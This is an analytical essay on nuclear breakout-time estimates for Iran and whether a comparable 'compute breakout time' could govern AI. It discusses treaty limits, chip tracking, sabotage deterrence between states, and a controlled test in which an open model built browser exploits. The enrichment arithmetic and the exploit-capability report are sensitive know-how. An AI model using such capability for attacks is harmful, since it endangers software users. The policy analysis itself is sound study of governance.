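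Breakout estimates could also understate the danger. Lincy and Milhollin point out that Iran could have used its 60% uranium directly in a gun-type bomb, the kind dropped on Hiroshima, which would not have needed a test. Iran already had enough for at least one, so its breakout time for that kind of bomb was zero. Such a weapon would have been larger and heavier, and they thought Iran unlikely to choose it when it could reach 90% so quickly.

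Another objection is that a government would be unlikely to risk so much to get material for a single bomb. Nephew argues in the Brookings article that a state with one rudimentary weapon becomes a target for a pre-emptive strike and has nothing left to retaliate with. Gambill called the standard figure "nominal" breakout time and distinguished it from "effective" breakout time, which runs until a state has enough uranium to be reasonably sure of a deployable weapon. A test would use up one weapon's worth of uranium, and a second weapon's worth would be enough only if the test succeeded, but North Korea had two failed tests in a row.

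This objection was much stronger in 2015 than in 2025. Under the deal, Iran's 5,060 centrifuges, at 1 SWU a year each, would have taken about five years to enrich enough uranium for five weapons, using the IAEA's significant quantity for each. By May 2025, Iran would have needed about a week, using Lincy and Milhollin's smaller amount of 20 kg per weapon. The one-weapon estimate was a poor guide to how quickly Iran could reach a realistic goal while the deal held, but a fairly good one by the time of the strikes.

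The estimates also did not show whether Iran wanted a bomb. Breakout time fell by at least half between early 2019 and mid-2020, yet the State Department reported in June 2020 that Iran was not engaged in key activities for designing or developing a weapon. Iran had told the IAEA about its breaches in advance, and the Arms Control Association saw them as a way to press for sanctions relief. Earlier, as US director of national intelligence, James Clapper had said that Iran weighed costs and benefits in its nuclear decisions.

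The association worried that governments would treat the breakout estimate as a deadline and use it to justify an attack, which might only persuade Iran to build a weapon as a deterrent. It still considered limits on breakout time a critical part of the deal. A long breakout time is useful even if a state has no plans for a bomb, because other governments can misjudge its intentions and those intentions can change.

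### Dashes at inspected plants and enrichment in secret

Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has diverted nuclear material from inspected sites and rushed to build a weapon. They think the likely reasons are that inspectors might detect the attempt before it succeeded, and that the state would become an outcast and invite an attack on the plants it was using. An earlier Congressional Research Service report judged that the IAEA would almost certainly detect such an attempt in Iran.

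Critics can take this record as evidence that the estimates describe a route no government would choose. But inspections and long breakout times may have discouraged governments from trying. Either way, nobody has been able to check a breakout estimate against a real breakout.

The one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but US intelligence agencies long thought it was more likely to use secret ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. The Fordow plant, which Iran built in secret for about 3,000 centrifuges, became public in 2009. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that 3,000 IR-2m machines would fit in a space about twice the size of a professional ice hockey rink, or in three smaller sites. With 3,000 IR-6 machines, which need about the same space, Iran could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in two and a half months. If it also moved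 some of its 20% or 60% enriched uranium to the secret site, the work would take days or weeks.

The deal addressed this problem through inspections. Iran accepted extra reporting and visits to undeclared sites, and the IAEA monitored the factories that made Iran's centrifuges. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment. But from February 2021 Iran withheld the recordings from the centrifuge factories, and in June 2022 it made the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment there. After that, inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the declared plants, but they had no good way to tell how many Iran had made and put elsewhere.

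### Whether stored centrifuges should count

Under the deal, Iran kept its surplus centrifuges, which would go into storage under IAEA monitoring, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that it was "laughable" to think Iran would leave them there during a breakout. He counted about 14,000 of them, in addition to the 5,060.

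Nephew accepted that Iran would use them but pointed out that its technicians would have to install, balance and spin up each machine, and that centrifuges tend to break if this is rushed. Iran had installed just over 5,000 machines in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year. It had never come close to installing 13,000 in a year, and inspectors would soon notice if it tried.

Extending the calculation for the deal's limits tests both positions. If all 14,000 extra machines had somehow been running from the first day, breakout time would have fallen from ten and a half months to less than three. If Iran had instead reinstalled 500 a month, its pace in the faster year, it would have needed about seven and a half months. This suggests that Kuperman was right that the stored machines mattered, but overestimated their effect unless Iran could have reinstalled them much faster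 than it had ever installed new ones. An estimate of one year seems to require slower reinstallation or centrifuges that each produce less than 1 SWU a year.

Before the deal, Gambill had also objected to a US proposal to disable the surplus centrifuges so that Iran could not quickly reconnect them. North Korea had reversed many such steps faster than expected, and Albright's institute could not identify any method of disabling them that would take more than six months to undo. Gambill wanted Iran to dismantle the machines instead. Nephew thought demanding their destruction would be the worst option, because Iran would then ask for a factory to replace broken centrifuges, and legitimate production would make parts for a secret plant harder to spot.

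Kuperman said that Iran could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form and turn it back into gas within weeks. Nephew replied that the 300 kg limit would apply to both forms. Gambill, quoting Albright, said that the limit worked only if Iran kept giving up newly enriched uranium, so Iran could start a breakout by pretending that a conversion plant had broken down or that a shipment was late.

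### Estimates without inspectors

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Shortly before the attacks, Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, but inspectors have still not seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

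On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported to its member states that it still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it just before the June 2025 strikes. The whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium were also unknown. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched stock more than a year earlier. He could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

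The United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A day earlier, Iran, Russia and China had told the board that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats against Iran had stopped (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

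There are signs that Iran is not enriching uranium. Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, testified in March 2026 that it had not resumed enrichment. In October Grossi said there was no indication that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's foreign minister has said that the enriched uranium is under rubble and that there is no plan to recover it. These statements may well be true, but they don't include the measured stock of uranium and the count of working centrifuges that a breakout calculation needs.

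Suppose Iran had a single hidden cascade of 174 IR-6 machines, each doing 6.6 SWU a year. The machines would take up less space than a tennis court, at one square metre each. If Iran could recover its 60% uranium, the cascade would need at best a little over four weeks to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. This uses Lincy and Milhollin's figure of 96 SWU for the remaining work. The cascade would need almost three and a half years if it started from natural uranium. Before June 2025 an inspector could have said which of these starting points applied, at least for the declared stock.

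## The case for a breakout time for AI compute

The idea comes from an appendix in which Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Both require heavy investment and a long, difficult production process, and both can be used for peaceful or harmful ends. Both can also be graded numerically, uranium by its enrichment and chips by measures such as operations per watt. They suggested that governments might track chip factories much as they track nuclear plants, and also track the chips that leave the factories and the data centres where the chips end up. Serial numbers, inspections and satellite images already help account for nuclear material, and could do the same for chips.

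They mentioned breakout time only for uranium, did not define one for AI, and admitted that the comparison has limits. Uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors find it at a border and identify it, but chips give off no such signal. Capable models have more uses than enriched uranium. The nuclear rules took decades and several crises to build and are still a patchwork. Copying is a more serious problem. A bomb design alone is rarely enough to get a state a bomb, but someone with moderate machine learning skill could use a model's leaked weights without repeating the training.

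### Controlling chips as states control uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI chips now have the strategic importance uranium had in the nuclear age, when states that secured it could negotiate treaties and limit the spread of weapons. They want governments to know reliably where high-end chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments' work would include tracking inventories, warning allies about suspicious shipments and checking that obsolete chips are out of use.

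Terrorist groups are not going to build chip factories, so the time from factories to chips hardly matters for them. It matters more for the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* that concerns rival great powers. The paper predicts that if one state made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat can deter only if rivals would discover the project and act before it finished. American negotiators wanted a one-year breakout time for Iran for much the same reason.

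Export rules could put pressure on states earlier. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). NPT members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fall short of IAEA safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, a country could buy large quantities of the best AI chips only if a new International AI Agency found that it met similar safeguards for AI.

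Belfield thinks this would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations arrive so quickly that a company cut off from them falls behind the frontier within years or even months. But old chips still perform as rated, so a state that only needed to complete a training run of a fixed size could use a stockpile until the chips wore out. Cutting off new chips would therefore do more to keep a state from the frontier than to keep it from reaching a fixed amount of training compute.

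He also assumes that frontier models will keep needing more compute. On the trend he cites, a single training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of H100-equivalents (H100e) and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and few states could hide a run that large. He concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped improving models or developers learnt to train them with much less compute.

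### A treaty limit and a state that leaves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has produced the most detailed proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a leading model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors. Any chip cluster larger than 16 H100e, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre.

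Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed, with low-precision arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the chip limit could therefore reach the monitored range in about a week, but Scher and colleagues consider a banned run impractical because it would take so long.

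On the same assumptions, a state with 100,000 H100s in declared data centres could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They think that if governments instead destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI services, and because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring at declared sites. Even the weekly or monthly checks that the IAEA might make on bomb-usable uranium would be far too slow to catch a three-hour breakout.

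They worry more about chip factories than about chips. A chip sold to a country typically adds to its capacity for only a few years, but a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. The notes to Article VI, which covers chip production, describe a country that joins the agreement, builds up an AI chip supply chain and then withdraws. Heinonen's "creep-out" in Iran involved a stock growing past an agreed limit, but this country might never break a rule while it was a member. It would leave with working factories and trained engineers, and its breakout time would be measured from that point.

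Several provisions would make this harder:

- Members could generally expect approval to sell chips to one another, but any transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one country, would need the consent of an Executive Council. The United States and China would be its first members.
- The council could cap annual chip production. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to build up a stockpile that would shorten a breakout after withdrawal.
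- Members would restrict research on better chips and better ways of making them.
- A country that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice. During that time it would hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently.
- If it then tried to build superintelligence, other countries could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The United States and China would be the hardest countries to hold to these rules. The council could act only by consensus, so either could veto a cap on its own chip production. A government that left the agreement to race ahead would have little reason to spend its last year dismantling factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States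 and China permanently shut off each other's data centres, but left them out of the draft.

### A pause defined by time

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, one advocate of an AI pause proposed defining the pause by breakout time, following the example of the 2015 Iran deal. The pause would set limits so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted model would need at least two to three years to develop one that could improve its successors without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. Most plans for a pause instead limit compute or freeze models at their present level.

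The argument for a breakout time is that a harmless model can still be too close to a dangerous one. Current models already help researchers build their successors, so each step may take less time than the one before. A government that permitted every model short of a dangerous one might have too little time to notice a violation. The advocate wants at least one year but proposes two to three, because nobody can estimate AI progress precisely. It would be better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one and get four months.

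The pause would mainly limit how capable a model could be and how many chips any one organisation could hold. A weaker model with twice as many chips might give the same breakout time as a stronger model. Negotiators with Iran could make a similar trade between centrifuges and enriched uranium, using the separative work formula to calculate equivalent amounts, but nobody has such a formula for models and chips.

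The advocate sees AI's ability to speed up research as a difference from uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half any quicker to produce. But enrichment does get easier as it progresses, and the last stretch to weapons grade takes by far the least work. The Iran deal kept Iran away from that stretch by capping enrichment at 3.67%. An analyst can calculate how much breakout time such a cap adds. The same calculation for AI would require knowing how much a permitted model speeds up research.

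The plan would also be painful to carry out. The advocate thinks fully automated AI research is one to two years away at the current pace, so a breakout time of two to three years would probably require destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. If someone published a more efficient training method during the pause, the permitted level might have to fall again.

### Three different clocks

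These proposals involve three lengths of time that are often treated together but start and stop at different points. Governments would use them for different decisions.

| What takes time | The clock starts from | The clock stops when | Policies that would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chips | Factories for processors, memory and packaging, plus any chips in stock | The state has enough chips for a training run of a stated size | Export controls on chipmaking equipment, caps on chip production, rules for leaving a treaty |
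| Training the model | Chips installed in working data centres | The run reaches a stated number of FLOP | Limits on unmonitored clusters, inspection of data centres |
| Reaching a dangerous capability | The best model a state is allowed to keep or can obtain, plus its chips and researchers | A model can do something that governments have defined as dangerous | The level at which to pause development, restrictions on research |

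Compute breakout time covers chip production and training. The two can overlap, because a state could start training before its last chips arrived.

Scher and colleagues' definition covers all three, because they measure breakout time from when a group starts trying to create a superintelligence until it succeeds. Their figure of a decade or more applies if a state would first have to rebuild a chip industry. The three hours calculated above cover only a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips already installed, and models of that size already exist. Both figures could be right, but quoting either as "the" AI breakout time would badly mislead a government that needed the other.

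An outsider could also tell more easily that a state had reached a given chip count or FLOP total than that it had built superintelligence. Chip counts and FLOP totals are definite thresholds, even if a state tries to conceal that it has reached them. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test for. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, in effect using a FLOP limit in place of a capability that can't be measured in advance. Belfield gives a similar reason for relying on compute, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

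### Why chips might be easier to count

Supporters of these proposals think governments could track AI chips better than nuclear technology, mainly because few companies are involved in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that control nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in chip production have only one. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Scher and colleagues. Belfield adds that the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could do most of the tracking.

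There are also relatively few chips to track. Belfield cites an estimate that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could distinguish them from other chips by their large HBM capacity and the circuits that multiply matrices. Each chip has a rated speed and could carry its own serial number, whereas outsiders sometimes had to guess how enriched Iran's uranium was.

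This argument is strongest for chips from the main international suppliers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, despite heavy investment, a home-grown Chinese alternative was "years if not decades away". By 2026 Huawei was making AI chips in large numbers, and its factories and suppliers do not report to the governments that would count the chips. A breakout estimate for China would need figures for this part of the supply.

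## The case against, and the measures analysts use instead

Many critics think the comparison with uranium fails for reasons other than poor data on China's chip output, so better figures would not settle whether a breakout time for AI makes sense. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections are that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the analogy can help even where the two technologies differ, because it gives people a vocabulary for strategy and because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

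That reply defends the comparison as a way of thinking. But a breakout time is a number, and calculating it requires a threshold amount, a production rate and a known starting point.

### A fixed quantity and a moving frontier

Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a given bomb design, the number of chips needed for a frontier training run is not fixed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. It puts the largest American runs at the time of writing at about 100,000 chips and cites estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. If a state took a year to assemble 100,000 chips, its rivals might by then be training on several hundred thousand, and an analyst who had defined the threshold as "a frontier run" would have to redo the estimate.

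Governments can avoid this by setting a fixed limit. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP does not rise when a company trains something bigger. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the models they can train within a fixed limit keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took less than a tenth as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, less than six months after GPT-5's release.

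Uranium has a milder version of this problem. Experts disagree about how much uranium a weapon needs, but their estimates do not shrink from one year to the next. A compute threshold would need a date and regular revision, and each revision would change the breakout time even if the state had built nothing new.

### Chips that survive the run

Chips can be reused, unlike the uranium in a bomb, so a new training run can start the same day the last one ends. A hundred thousand chips that finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days could complete about fifteen such runs in a year. Most of the waiting comes before the first run, so a breakout time for that run is a poor guide to how quickly later runs could follow.

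Centrifuges can also be reused, but each additional weapon takes another full round of separative work and more uranium feed. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about ten and a half months to enrich enough uranium for its first weapon and about five years to enrich enough for five. The chips in this example would finish five runs in under four months.

Chips can also speed up later AI research, because they run the models that help researchers build new models. Nobody knows how much faster the research would go, which is a serious problem for any breakout estimate that ends when a model becomes dangerous. The speedup matters less for an estimate that ends at a stated number of FLOP, because a better model might eventually help engineers improve a chip factory but will not add many wafers within a month.

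### Getting a model without training one

The objection that models can be copied is harder to answer. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice. Once a developer releases an AI model openly, little can stop it from spreading, and removing its safety guardrails by further training is cheap. Without a frontier training run, a state could use an openly released model, steal a model's weights, or train its own model on the output of a stronger one (distillation).

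A state that relies on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives up more the further those models trail the best closed ones. The latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each of the best open models, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out in November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

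Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months on its own index in October 2025, and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026. Open models trail further in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put that lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months. Barry found a similar gap in October 2026 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

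All of these figures may be too low. According to *How far behind are open models*, the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, although some private tests may exaggerate it by running open models through services that degrade them. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Open models seem to lag the companies' released models by three to seven months, and their unreleased models by longer.

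Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a much smaller gap, from a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on the LiveBench benchmark. Percentages like this are harder to interpret than a lag in months because they depend heavily on the test. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2. On another Artificial Analysis index, it scored 28% below Claude Fable 5.2, according to the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

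A model several months old is enough to pose some dangers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Knowing how long a state would need to train such a model would not help a government worried about this ability, because the state can download one.

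Supporters of a compute breakout time can reply that someone has to train a model before anyone can copy it, so a treaty that stopped all training runs above a certain size would leave nothing new above that size to copy. Without a treaty, a state that relies on copying stays behind the leaders and depends on what they release or fail to protect. That dependence may be becoming a greater disadvantage. Tom's Hardware reports that American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation and that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, though several Chinese companies deny relying on the technique.

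The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, only four months after o1 and at a much lower cost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, concluded that OpenAI's advantage had been short-lived, but not that compute had stopped mattering. Rhodium Group expected the leading developers to adopt DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to build bigger models.

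Copying matters much less for uranium than for AI, because a copied bomb design does not supply the fissile material. A compute breakout time is useful to governments only if its threshold is set above the level of the best model the state can already download or steal.

A state can also rent compute from data centres abroad, which makes a breakout estimate based on its own factories too long. Countries buy enrichment abroad too. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States pursues arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. But those countries never operate the foreign centrifuges, whereas a customer who rents chips decides what the chips compute.

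However, the owner of rented chips can cut the customer off. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips after Washington tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese companies. Deciding whether to count rented chips is much like deciding whether to count Iran's stored centrifuges. Rented chips shorten a breakout only if they are available when the state needs them, and for long enough to finish the run.

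### What a first run would give a state

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas the value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even an old and crude one changes how other states treat its owner. On this view, a state that completes a training run of 10^26 FLOP gets a better model, but nothing like a deterrent.

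Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no clear line between peaceful and harmful use. A country can run power reactors without making weapons-grade uranium, but a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. Most large training runs are also commercial, so an alarm triggered by every large run would mostly flag new products. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

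The nuclear case is less clear-cut than this contrast suggests, since Nephew and Gambill both thought that enough uranium for one bomb would not give Iran a dependable deterrent. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence might have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks, Scher and their colleagues are worried about superintelligence of that kind, so they and their critics are partly arguing about different systems.

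Warning can also be useful when a breakout would not end in a deterrent. If a government knew that a rival was six months from a model much better at hacking, it could spend those months repairing its own systems, even if it did not believe the model would change the balance of power overnight.

AI Frontiers also objects that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. But Iran also learnt to build centrifuges despite export controls, and breakout time became a useful measure because Iran could enrich uranium. AI Frontiers grants that export controls give the country imposing them some time before competitors catch up, and a compute breakout time would be one way to estimate how much.

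### The measures analysts use now

Analysts usually describe China's position in other ways. The figures in this table come from Epoch AI and CSIS.

| Measure | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute output | In 2026 Huawei will make less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia | Who is adding compute faster? |
| Years behind in chip performance | Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030 | How good are the chips a country can make for itself? |
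| Total compute held | 4.6 million AI chips in China and 14.3 million in the United States, as projected for the end of 2025 | How much compute could a country use now? |

The 4% compares two companies' output in one year. Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as high as 6%, which would make little difference. The comparison is useful for judging whether Huawei can replace Nvidia as a supplier, or whether Chinese companies will be able to serve as many customers as American ones, but a government can't use it to work out how long China would need for a particular training run.

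If all of Huawei's 2026 output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, were used for one training run at half its peak speed, it would finish 10^26 FLOP in under three days and 10^28 FLOP in nearly nine months, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per H100. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is the same in both cases. Real runs would be slower, since about half of these chips are a version designed for answering users' queries and customers will want many of the others. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for one model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

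A country's share can also fall while it gets closer to a fixed threshold. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. Each year, a chipmaker that only doubled its output would lose a fifth of its share but halve the time it needs to make the chips for a given run. Share would not have helped with Iran either. Under the 2015 deal, Iran's centrifuges could do about 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, while a large commercial plant does millions, but this comparison does not show whether governments would have had a year's warning.

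Comparisons of chip output also depend on the unit. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in processing power but 3.2% in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory. Another measure is where the chips end up. Bogaart and colleagues say that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. China's share includes imported chips, which a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia leaves out.

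China's lag in chip performance is a poor measure of its lag in AI. Huawei's most powerful chip this year has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip for late 2028 to come close to one that Nvidia released in late 2024. Yet in December 2026 the best Chinese open model was only three months behind the best public American one. Chinese developers can make up for weaker domestic chips by buying or renting foreign ones, learning from foreign models, and using more chips for longer. The chip lag is still useful for estimating how many Chinese chips a given training run would need, and therefore how much factory capacity and electricity.

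A country's total compute is the closest equivalent to the starting stock in a breakout calculation. CSIS's projection gives the United States about three times as many AI chips as China. This gap is much smaller than the one between Nvidia and Huawei because China's total includes about 2.7 million chips that Nvidia modified for the Chinese market. The count treats weak and strong chips alike and leaves out smuggled ones. CSIS thinks national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in at least one laboratory, and it believed China could probably already match the largest American clusters of 100,000 chips. Judging whether China can reach such a threshold is close to estimating a breakout time.

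The best measure depends on what a government fears. If the danger is that a rival will have more or better AI at any given time, a ratio is the right measure, and a breakout time to some fixed number of FLOP could be falsely reassuring. If the danger begins at a particular scale of training, the government needs to know how much warning it would have, and the rival's share of world output matters only insofar as it affects that time. When the threshold is the current frontier, breakout time also becomes a relative measure, because each larger run by the leaders lengthens everyone else's breakout time.

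### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what AI is for, and better data will not resolve it. The rest is about three questions of fact.

- **How much training compute would be enough for the ability a government wants warning of, and how quickly is that amount falling?** Supporters of a compute breakout time think a FLOP limit can stand in for the ability well enough to be useful. Critics expect better methods and open models to make any limit obsolete. If estimates of the amount differ by a factor of a hundred, estimates of the training time on the same chips will too.
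- **How fast could the state make working AI chips?** The answer depends on its factories for processors, memory and packaging, and on how many of their products work. AI Frontiers thinks Chinese companies can catch up in time, while Epoch AI expects shortages of memory and weaker chips to hold Huawei back until at least 2030.
- **How many chips does the state already have or control, and how many could it hide?** Belfield and other supporters think a small number of manufacturers makes chips easy to trace. Critics point to smuggling. If the state already has enough chips for the run, its factories hardly matter and the breakout time is only the time needed for training.

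## How much compute would count as enough

Analysts who use the IAEA's significant quantity calculate the time to the same amount of uranium, even if their other assumptions differ. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent amount of training compute. They could choose a fixed number of FLOP, the size of the largest current training run, or the compute needed to train a model with a specified ability.

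### Three kinds of threshold

A fixed number of FLOP is the simplest threshold, and lawmakers already use one. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Neither number is based on a physical quantity like critical mass. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous.

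A fixed limit also covers more models every year. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with more models or keep raising the limit. A breakout estimate has the same problem, because once dozens of companies have passed a threshold, knowing that a state is about to pass it is not a useful warning.

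A threshold set at the current frontier run keeps up with the leading developers, but "frontier" could mean the largest run or the best model. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. A state could therefore match the largest run without matching the best model.

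Outsiders often don't know how much compute the leading developers' training runs use. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may infer the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate of the chips needed to match such a run would be off by the same factor.

A specific ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, is closest to what the IAEA's figure represents, since governments care more about the bomb than the uranium. But an analyst must then convert that ability into FLOP. The online post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* offers a rule of thumb in its title. By that rule, handling tasks 25 times as long as today's models can would take about 100 times the compute. A commenter on the post warned that such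 trends may change as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

### From a training run to a number of chips

Any of these thresholds ends up as an amount of training compute. The formula for training compute, rearranged, turns it into a number of chips:

N = C / (F × u × D)

N is the number of chips, C the training compute in FLOP, F the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, u the share of that speed the run achieves (the utilisation) and D the length of the run in seconds.

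A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the figure for Grok 4, would need about 165,000 chips if each performed 10^15 FLOP/s at 35% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip would contribute 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The assumed speed is roughly that of an Nvidia H100, so the count is in H100-equivalents (H100e). A run ten times as large would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same 100 days.

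The utilisation is realistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to Epoch AI, and used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures imply that the chips averaged 38% of their peak speed.

| Run or limit | Training compute (FLOP) | H100e needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's ban | 10^24 | 330 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 3,300 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,900 |
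| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12,600 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | 21,000 |
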